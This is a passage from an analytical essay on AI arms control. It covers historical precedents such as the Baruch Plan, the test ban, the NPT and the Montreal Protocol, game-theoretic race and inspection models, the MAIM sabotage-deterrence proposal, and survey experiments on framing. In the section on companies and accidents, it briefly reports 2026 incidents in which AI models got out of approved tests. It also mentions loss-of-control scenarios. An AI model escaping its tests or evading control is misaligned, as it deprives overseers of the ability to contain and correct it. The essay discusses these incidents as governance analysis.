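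Much of the public quarrel was over the veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably made no strategic difference, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. The more serious disagreement was over who would take the first risk. In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. According to *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, the haggling continued until the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

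Even so, the United States had officially proposed to give up its monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this openness to radical ideas to the circumstances of 1945. Many people expected atomic bombs to destroy cities in any future major war. They had just lived through a terrible war and felt that ordinary politics had failed. Governments were already founding the UN and other new institutions. The scientists who had built the bomb were famous and campaigned for international control.

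This openness lasted about a year. In February and March 1946, the news included a Soviet spy ring, a missed deadline for Soviet troops to leave Iran, and Churchill's "Iron Curtain" speech. Truman had lost interest by the middle of the year, around the time Baruch was speaking publicly about "the quick and the dead." Some officials had supported the plan only because negotiations were popular and they could blame Moscow if the talks failed. A year later, even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks.

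Moving faster would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe consider its failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat it. They also caution that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Still, the alarm at the time was the strongest in the history of arms control, and it did not lead either government to trust the other.

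American officials also disagreed about how much time they had. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually estimated that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was relying partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so people outside that effort could not properly question his estimate. An official who accepted it could be terrified of atomic war and still see no hurry to negotiate an agreement that gave up the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, about when Bush and Conant had suggested it would.

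### The hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev tried to end the Cuban missile crisis with messages that took hours to arrive. Eight months later they agreed on a hotline to fix that delay. It was also about the easiest agreement they could have made, since neither side had to limit a weapon or admit an inspector.

A test ban was harder to agree on. Fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed the public since the 1950s, and both governments said they wanted to stop all testing. But seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted seven.

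Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could live with and how much spying it would risk by letting foreigners in. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work and about the treaty's wording, so settling on five might not have been enough. Still, neither government had accepted the other's number, even after the closest approach to nuclear war in history.

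In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow dropped underground tests from the test ban treaty and finished within two weeks. States could detect explosions in the air, in space and under water from a distance, so no inspector had to enter anyone's territory. The treaty ended fallout from American and Soviet tests in the open air, as frightened parents had asked. It did much less to slow the arms race. The two powers moved their tests underground and carried out more there than they ever had above ground. States did not agree on the text of a comprehensive ban until 1996.

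The Cuban missile crisis probably did speed up the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, since Kennedy and Khrushchev had both seen how easily they could lose control of events. But they finished quickly by leaving out a ban on underground tests, the part that needed inspectors. Governments in a hurry over AI could do something similar, for instance by agreeing to exchange warnings about incidents and postponing any limit on training.

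### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the mid-1960s, Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the United States and the Soviet Union expected a wave of new nuclear states and formed a tacit partnership to stop it. They began negotiating in earnest in Geneva in 1965 and had a treaty three years later.

Boudreaux and colleagues, RAND researchers whose argument Hatz summarises, say that the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate in 1968 but not in 1946 because they first had to become vulnerable to each other. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and an agreement might have made that advantage permanent. By the late 1960s each could destroy the other with or without a treaty, and both stood to lose if more countries acquired the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that a broad agreement on AI is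 unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance in AI would be and what they would gain from mutual restraint.

The order of events fits this explanation, but it also fits others. China's test gave both powers a new reason to worry, and both wanted to keep West Germany from having its own nuclear weapons. They had also cooperated in founding the IAEA in 1957, when the Soviet Union had only a small force able to reach American cities. Mutual vulnerability may have been necessary before the superpowers would limit themselves, as they did in 1972, but the case is weaker for the NPT, whose firm restrictions fell on other countries.

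The treaty they obtained was weak at first. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, in its summary of the same essay, compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. The treaty was to last only 25 years and lacked effective verification. France and China stayed out, and so did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that governments greatly strengthened nuclear inspections after the Gulf War of 1991 because of the discovery that Iraq had come close to a bomb despite being inspected. It helped that they already had an agency, trained inspectors and a treaty to build on. Baker adds that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections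 of the long-range missiles that mattered more to them.

A larger set of agreements also suggests that fear alone does not produce good verification. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control treaties concluded between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight, not even a duty to consult. In the 1990s, a hopeful time when people were much less afraid of nuclear war than in 1962, states made 17 new agreements with independent verification. They made none in the following decade.

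Wan and colleagues, working at a two-day research event, conclude that verification needs trust at a moment when both sides are highly vulnerable. This explanation is plausible, but they can't test it with their data, which show when states accepted verification but not how vulnerable or trusting those states felt.

### Ozone

The ozone agreements of the 1980s show how governments responded to a danger unrelated to war. Scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were thinning the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments decided in 1981 to draft a convention and adopted it in Vienna in March 1985. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that the convention disappointed many people because it dealt with research and monitoring and contained no controls. Two months later, scientists reported a hole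 in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to limit CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals.

The United States and its allies proposed a deadline for a binding ozone protocol before the ozone hole was public, so action did not simply follow alarm. At the end of the Vienna conference, they introduced a resolution that set 1987 as the target. Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), which draws on a history by the American negotiator Richard Benedick, reports that European industry opposed the resolution and many governments were unenthusiastic. The resolution also provided for a workshop where governments could examine the science and costs together before bargaining. According to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*, this groundwork made a quick response to the hole possible.

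Benedick writes that the science "remained speculative" during the Montreal Protocol talks of 1986 and 1987 and that few observers expected strong controls. *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) presents the protocol as the first complete application of that principle to the global environment, meaning that governments acted before they had full proof. The 1987 protocol required a cut of only about half in CFCs, but governments tightened it repeatedly and have since ended more than 98 per cent of the production and use of ozone-depleting substances.

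People were afraid in this case too, mainly of skin cancer, but the danger was gradual and statistical, and no city had been destroyed. Countries can evidently reach a binding agreement in little more than two years without the kind of fear that nuclear weapons cause.

Cooperation like that on ozone may require conditions that AI lacks. A small number of companies made CFCs and could develop substitutes, and no government thought that refrigerants would decide the balance of power. Advanced AI models have no safe substitute that does the same things, and the US and Chinese governments both regard AI as a source of national strength. Governments have also agreed for decades that climate change is dangerous and still find it hard to act, which is a reason not to expect too much from the ozone case.

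### What so few cases can prove

These cases are few, and most involve the same two governments in the same rivalry, so they are not independent tests. We cannot know how 1946 would have gone without the spy scandal, or if Roosevelt, who died four months before Hiroshima, had still been in office. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the episode as a single observation that one large shock could have changed. They advise readers to learn from how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions, and to put less weight on the outcome.

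Chance also affects which cases are available to study. If the Soviet submarine near Cuba had fired its nuclear torpedo, nobody would cite the crisis as a spur to arms control. Historians also tend to start with an institution and look back for a shock, and in the twentieth century they could nearly always find one. A fair test would also include the alarms that produced nothing, which the table omits.

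### Whether states can act before a disaster

Chesterman (2026) takes the pessimistic side of the dispute over AI in *Architecture Without an Architect*, arguing that major change in global institutions "requires crisis", as the League of Nations required the First World War and the United Nations the Second. He accepts the Montreal Protocol as an example of swift action, but says that AI is moving fast and that governments do not agree on the danger and are even less willing to act together. When the UN discussed AI institutions in 2024, he writes, there was neither the will nor the money for anything ambitious.

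In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) make the milder claim that governance often follows *perceived* extreme risk. One of their examples is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which states concluded without first suffering a biological catastrophe. If they are right, a convincing warning could partly replace a disaster as a motive for agreement. The example is only partly encouraging, because the convention has no verification system, and major powers blocked one in 2001.

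*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, published by Shaw, Herzog and Potter in July 2026, makes the case for acting early. It argues that the leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules, and that a decision to release a model can directly affect the danger from weapons of mass destruction. It calls for governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology together, as Arms Control Today puts it, "before today's choices become tomorrow's constraints". This is a good reason to act early, but it does not show that states will do so.

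In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised May 2026), Canfil tries to explain why states so rarely agree to limit weapons before they exist. States keep new weapons secret so that others cannot copy them, but secrecy also prevents them from knowing who is ahead. By the time the leader discovers that a rival is close behind, the weapon usually exists or is about to. Agreeing to limit a technology in advance therefore appeals only to an unusually far-sighted government that expects its lead to be short. Canfil supports this with data on such agreements since 1850 and with two little-known cases, weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea.

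Canfil's theory fits the American mistake of 1945 well. Groves's twenty-year estimate made delay look safe, whereas anyone who believed Bush and Conant had a reason to bargain at once. The theory also suggests that advocates of an early AI agreement should spend less time describing catastrophe and more time showing Washington that its lead may not last. Officials who hope to negotiate later from a two-year lead are betting that the lead will last. But seabed and weather weapons were never central to anyone's defence, so Canfil's successful cases may be a poor guide to a technology that both powers badly want.

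A coalition of willing states can act without the leading powers. Wan and colleagues recommend the method behind the ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In 2007 a group of states agreed on the goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaigners. The resulting convention gained 111 signatures, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons since. Wan and colleagues expect a similar treaty on autonomous weapons to spread a standard gradually. A treaty without the United States and China would achieve much less against a danger that comes mainly from their laboratories.

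In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the aim itself. They start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which is also why other writers want limits. As their objection implies, acting early helps only if the agreement is good. Chesterman describes the usual dilemma about timing, in which rules are easy to make while a technology is new and its risks uncertain, but hard to impose once the risks are clear.

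The events of 2026 fall somewhere between a warning and a disaster. In April Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview, which could find more than ten thousand weaknesses in supposedly secure software. By June the company was urging its rivals to pursue a form of arms control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) describes this effort as perhaps imperative and certainly difficult. Chesterman saw signs that the model was changing governments' calculations about dangerous AI. The Paris Declaration came quickly, four months after the July attack on Hugging Face, but it was weak.

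Much of the disagreement is about whether there will be a serious warning from AI that people survive. Iraq's weapons programme was a warning of that kind, and governments responded by repairing a system they already had. If AI accidents get worse gradually, governments could do the same again. But people who expect the first major loss of control to be irreversible cannot count on learning from it, so they have to want binding limits beforehand, even though states have rarely agreed to them. Both views support starting now on whatever takes longest to prepare. Baker recommends developing ways to inspect AI chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and setting up an incomplete verification system that governments could extend quickly once they were willing.

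## What formal models show about racing and inspection

Strategists used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study the nuclear arms race, and writers on AI now use several of the same games. A model makes the nuclear comparison precise because its author has to state what a country gains by racing, what it loses in a disaster and how soon its rival would notice cheating. Readers can then ask whether those quantities are similar for warheads and AI.

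### The prisoner's dilemma

In the simplest model, two states each choose to race or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of R, and if both race, each gets P. If only one races, it gets T and the other gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, although both would be better off if both held back.

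*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives an AI race of this kind. It assumes that each country values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows progress, a country that does more of it falls behind, so both countries do the minimum. The paper justifies the assumption by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and loss of control a later one. But a country with these preferences gives no weight to a disaster that would strike both sides, so the model cannot show how fear of such a disaster would change the country's behaviour.

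Restraint becomes possible if the states play repeatedly and each threatens to race for good once it catches the other cheating. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one, and let n be the number of rounds before the other side discovers cheating. A state that always holds back receives R in every round, worth R / (1 − d) in total. A cheat receives T for n rounds and P ever after, worth (T(1 − dⁿ) + P dⁿ) / (1 − d). Cheating doesn't pay if

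dⁿ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The payoffs in this table are invented for illustration.

| Case | T | R | P | n | Lowest d that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Slower detection | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Lasting monopoly for a cheat | 20 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Catastrophic race | 5 | 3 | −10 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Monopoly and catastrophe | 20 | 3 | −10 | 1 | 0.57 |

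A government may give the next round little weight because it is impatient or because it doubts there will be one. If a round lasts a year, a d of 0.5 could describe a patient government that thinks the contest has an even chance of ending each year.

Urgency can therefore make an agreement easier or harder to keep. Fear of disaster lowers P, and with the payoffs in the fourth row even a short-sighted government would keep the agreement. Belief that somebody will soon win the race lowers d, which makes cheating more attractive. People who warn about superintelligence often believe both, and also that the winner's advantage would last. With the payoffs in the last row, restraint requires a slightly higher d than in the starting case, but their expectation that the race will end soon lowers d.

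The third row is too favorable to restraint, because it assumes that the other state can still punish the cheat after one round. If the cheat won a permanent monopoly before anyone noticed, the other state could not punish it, and no value of d would be high enough. The fourth row's weakness is that the threat of lasting racing is believable only if S is below −10, which means that each state would rather suffer the catastrophe than be dominated.

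### Chicken and the trust dilemma

If catastrophe is the worst outcome, the game is chicken, named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Each state would rather give way than race into catastrophe, so neither can easily convince the other that it would answer cheating by racing too. A bold state may race openly and expect its rival to back down. Suppose T is 5, R is 3, S is 0 and P is −10, and neither state can predict which will yield. In the symmetric equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its behaviour, each races with a probability of one in six, so both race about once in 36 games. A worse catastrophe lowers the probability of racing, but never to zero.

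Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, describes the developers of superintelligence as playing chicken and expects them to continue "well past the point of prudence". He proposes reducing T through public endorsement of the principle that cheats should lose more than they gained. If enough people endorsed it, a future superintelligence could learn of the principle and withhold the reward from makers who had cheated. This would deter a cheat only if it believed that its own creation might turn against it on moral grounds. Manheim concedes that an AI might not care about the agreement, but argues that building such an AI would be even more foolish for the cheat.

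*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to winning alone. If superintelligence gave a decisive military advantage, rivals would have reason to attack the project building it. To provide that advantage, the system would have to improve extremely fast, and its makers would be most likely to lose control of it then. Even if they kept control, the system would concentrate enough power to threaten democracy. If these dangers reduce T below R, the right side of the inequality becomes negative and any value of d satisfies it. Each state still needs assurance that its rival will hold back, because holding back alone could leave it dominated.

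*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, and calculates how bad the outcomes must be before pausing serves each state's own interest. The model includes the size of the lead because the state ahead may pause from a position of strength, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners.

Fear has no effect at all in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In a nuclear standoff, the paper calculates how large a prize would have to be before a first strike was worth attempting:

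V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the destruction if it does not, and I is the cost of striking. If I is 1, π is 0.5 and D is 100, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least 102. Doubling D raises that threshold to 202, and cutting π to 0.1, with D back at 100, raises it to 910. Waiting keeps the peace, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to wait. In the paper's model of the AI race, however, a state's restraint does not change the likelihood of a disaster, so D counts equally against waiting and deploying and cancels out.

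This appears to contradict the fourth row of the table because the two models differ on whether a government believes that its rival's restraint depends on its own. That belief holds in the repeated game, so holding back reduces the danger, but it does not hold in the preemption model. A government that hears only that AI could be catastrophic may therefore conclude that it should develop it first. To hold back, it also needs some reason to think that its rival would stop if it did.

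### Leaders, laggards and safety research

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, presents the race model that bears most directly on safety policy. Hatz describes the model as combining the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with features of patent races, such as uncertainty and the advantage of being first.

Each of two states has level 1, 2 or 3 knowledge of a technology and some chance of moving up a level every round. In each round a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and each state's payoff in a disaster is −1, where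 e is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for enmity. By assumption, each state would therefore rather lose the race than share in a disaster.

Making the technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example, e is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, only the state that is behind holds off. Below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states would start deploying. Further cuts from there would reduce that chance.

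The percentages follow from invented values and don't measure the risk from real AI systems. They also describe the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, so actual rivals might do worse. The mechanism is still believable, and because of it Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until the gains are large, or work on making a weaker version safe so that states choose it instead. The advice is different for bitter enemies, who may already be deploying the riskiest versions, in which case safety work simply helps.

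The model also suggests that the greatest danger comes from a hostile laggard that is close enough to win, but only by cutting corners on safety. Such a laggard may provoke the leader into taking more risk too. A close race is not always the most dangerous, because a state that has drawn level can compete with a safer version. A state that is far behind may give up. American officials who want a longer lead over China before they negotiate should consider whether that lead would make China give up or cut corners.

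*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support. Participants in a simulated race chose unsafe development more readily when they were behind, and they responded to their opponent's most recent move. However, the game was simplified, and participants did not face the stakes that a government would.

Learning more about a rival can also make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) uses a related model and finds that two states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may drastically reduce safety when they learn they are close. Sharing information lowers the risk overall, except when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Many people expect superintelligence to be such a case, so inspectors could do harm by revealing how close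 the two sides are.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal similar to the nuclear bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for coming first are high, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard falls within a limited range.

Lower enmity never increases the risk in the Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model. Since enmity (e) in the model really measures how bad it is to lose, a country can also reduce it by making defeat less harmful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes roughly this for the United States. It would have the country prioritise resilience and defences against an adversary's AI, without racing or restricting the pace of AI.

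### How much inspection a state can bear

Detection time, n, is fixed in the simple repeated game, but states can shorten it by admitting inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why they rarely do. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state with nothing to hide could prove it by opening its territory.

In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. The monitoring state can offer concessions in return for restraint and withdraw them if it detects cheating. Inspections must therefore make detection likely enough to deter secret arming. But inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn where the permitted ones are, how a base is defended and what the army lacks. If they would learn so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting the knowledge than by keeping the agreement, the inspected state foresees this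 and refuses to let them in.

An agreement needs a level of openness high enough to deter cheating but low enough not to expose the inspected state to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that cheating is deterred only when inspectors have at least a 70 per cent chance of catching it, but any access giving them more than a 50 per cent chance would expose the state to attack. No agreement is then possible. If a new instrument lets inspectors reach 80 per cent before the access becomes dangerous, any level from 70 to 80 per cent would work.

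Without this trade-off, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat, because inspectors could be everywhere and a state that started to arm would gain no more time than it would have had without a deal. This would surprise anyone who thinks AI's potential for decisive advantage rules out arms control in principle. In the model, the obstacle is what else inspectors would see while checking compliance.

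Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three very different settings. In one, the great powers between the world wars limited battleships without inspections because spies could count them in the dockyards. They could not limit aircraft or armies that way, since civilian factories could quickly switch to military production and conscripts could quickly be called up. Britain refused inspectors partly because they would show France how small its stockpiles were. In another, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in Iraq even though he had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, and Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. The inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the security office that protected him, at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him.

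The third setting, the Cold War, includes a successful agreement. In the early 1980s the United States asked for inspections "anytime anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them at its own plants. Its negotiators later designed a sensor for a single factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Both governments came to see the risk as mild and signed the treaty in 1987.

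The three rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in important cases, but it did not necessarily cause all that spending. In each case, other disputes could also have prevented an agreement.

### Whether better monitoring helps

Daley applies this theory to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a compute threshold. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed, and a joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Both countries could keep developing AI, and each would get some warning of what the other was doing. That warning is valuable only if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent.

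Like a missile silo, a large data centre is big, fixed and observable from a distance, but what happens inside it is more like biotechnology. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the same chips can serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) treats biotechnology as part of a general problem, which is that nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses. Records that prove a run was permitted may also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computers.

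Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem can worsen another. If analysts get better at finding hidden runs in the data, they also get better at inferring secrets from it. The inspected country then supplies less data. It must also allow for what an adversary could extract from stored records with future tools. Less data leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to that doubt and demand stricter checks, which expose more secrets.

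A state could muffle an underground nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity. Opponents of a comprehensive test ban assumed this would be easy and called any remaining possibility unacceptable, while supporters stressed how hard it was. The science limited the argument but could not settle the political question of how much doubt a government should tolerate, as the 1963 dispute over annual inspections also showed.

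Daley wants monitoring systems to be "filterable", so that the inspected country can check exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants experts from both sides to test methods together, including by trying to defeat them, before negotiating positions are fixed. A group of seismologists and other scientists did this with methods for detecting nuclear tests, but it took two decades. He writes that a system that finds a forbidden run after the developer has finished and copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning.

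His loop is plausible, though he cannot measure its strength. The missile factory sensor shows that a technical improvement can also make checks both more convincing and less intrusive. Whether AI monitoring does the same depends largely on its design.

Baker is more hopeful for that reason. He reviewed three kinds of nuclear verification: for non-proliferation, for limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and for test bans. The strongest widely used system of each kind had no known major failures, although weaker earlier systems did. He then considered rules on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips, verified by checks built into the chips.

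For each main obstacle, he asks whether states overcame an equally hard one in nuclear arms control. States disclosed the locations of their nuclear plants, and the superpowers even disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, so disclosing the locations of data centres should be bearable. By his rough calculations, inspecting chips in data centres would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less. Secrecy concerns would be manageable if engineers developed a way to inspect chips without exposing the data on them.

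Much of the disagreement between Baker and Daley is about that "if". Baker thinks research could make private inspection possible, while Daley thinks it is still conjecture that it would work against a hostile state. Baker discusses only verification and does not claim that states would want the treaty. He notes that states were likely to accept less of a burden from checks on AI than from checks on nuclear weapons, because AI security was a lower priority when he wrote in 2023.

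Researchers have since done much design work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, examines the trade-off between transparency and security and the difficulty of proving that something is not happening, but finds that AI verification may be workable. *If you can't trust then verify* explains an August 2026 draft scheme by a researcher named Cankaya that would let adversaries check what happens inside a data centre. Daley cites a method that measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks. These are proposals and tests, and no two rival governments have yet put such a system into operation.

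Detecting and responding to violations quickly may be harder than protecting secrets during inspections. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) links the growth of computing to the time a state has to respond after detecting a violation, and therefore to what it takes to deter one. Its monitoring cost includes resources but not the risk of exposing secrets. A full assessment would need both, because the quickest way to detect violations sooner is often to inspect more closely, which can expose secrets.

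### Deterrence by sabotage

If inspection fails, states might still restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed this in 2025 under the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). A state would respond to a rival's bid for dominance covertly at first, for example by spoiling a training run, and would physically damage data centres if necessary. To keep the arrangement stable, states would explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let other states see into them.

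AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM, unlike mutual assured destruction, does not rely mainly on the threat of retaliation. A nuclear power can strike back after an attack, but a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds. The saboteur must therefore know how close the rival is, and misjudging this in either direction could be disastrous.

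MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the assumptions any such scheme needs. Outsiders must be able to recognise and interrupt some stage of AI progress, and interrupting it must prevent smarter-than-human systems. If progress comes from better algorithms on ordinary hardware, both assumptions may fail. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by an author who had earlier criticised the idea with two RAND colleagues, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country has the means to carry it out short of nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only deterrent left, which would be dangerously unstable.

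Defenders such as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) can answer part of this. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, they argue that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. On that view, attempts at sabotage are likely with or without a doctrine, and the doctrine is meant to make them predictable. That is a fair reason to discuss escalation in advance, but it does not show that the threats would deter, because a government may be willing to sabotage a rival but unable to do it in time.

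A leader might instead reassure its rival that it would not abuse its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this by adapting older work on how states signal resolve. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If it does not, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. The rival does not know in advance whether the leader is the kind that would. A promise alone is weak evidence, because a state bent on domination would make the same one. A signal is more convincing if it would leave the leader worse off should it later exploit its advantage, for instance because it gives others some control over the leader's data centres.

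### Companies, accidents and domestic politics

Most of these models have two players, both states. AI companies also race each other within a country, so two governments could agree to hold back and still face pressure from firms that want to continue. A company can also break an agreement without its government's knowledge. American inspectors might mistake a Chinese firm's undeclared training run for cheating by the Chinese government. If the agreement relies on a threat to race permanently after any cheating, one such episode would end it.

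Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring may miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. They note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, but a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain because honest states would sometimes be punished. The incidents of 2026, in which models got out of tests that companies had approved, suggest that unintended violations could be common in AI. Penalties that increase in steps, such as extra inspections and then a suspension of market access, would suit accidents better, and Daley recommends them. He also observes that laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers, which would carry out much of the monitoring, have different secrets and incentives.

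Scholars disagree about how domestic politics affects arms control. Coe and Vaynman argue that it obstructs arms control only because the trade-off is usually severe, which gives hawks good reason to object. Daley, following the historian Nancy Gallagher, thinks opponents can exploit even small doubts to raise the standard of proof. Vaynman's 2026 book gives domestic politics a larger and more positive role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, the book argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

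The weight a country gives to the future, d, depends partly on who governs it and how long they expect to stay in power, so a model with a fixed d cannot represent the effect of a change in government. The American and Chinese officials who met in Geneva in 2024, for example, lost their channel for talks when the administration in Washington changed.

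## What surveys and experiments show about framing

Formal models take each government's preferences as given, but those preferences depend partly on what voters fear and will accept. Researchers have varied the wording people read to see whether mentioning extinction or a race against China changes their answers, but apparently they have not yet tested the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons.

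### Talk of catastrophe and present harms

Some critics of the nuclear comparison expect people who hear about catastrophe to worry less about the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival. Other groups read headlines about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them uniform.

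Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though the second of these increases was statistically uncertain. In the third experiment, participants in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

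One exception came from the second experiment, where people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without a correction, three or four would be expected to pass the 5 per cent test by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

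This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge. However, people can rate themselves very worried about every risk, while a minister with one bill to pass has to choose between them. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as concluding that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", which is more cautious than the article's title. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but leaves open the question of how such discussion affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

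Campaigners worry instead that talk of extinction doesn't move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Both findings could be true, because people may remain worried about their jobs after reading about extinction and still be more likely to join a campaign about jobs.

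### Words about a race

The experiment closest to arms control was part of a survey of Americans from around 2018, described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Every participant first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on autonomous weapons, cyber operations and other systems. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a National Security Council official urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk in a warning that the race could lead to catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

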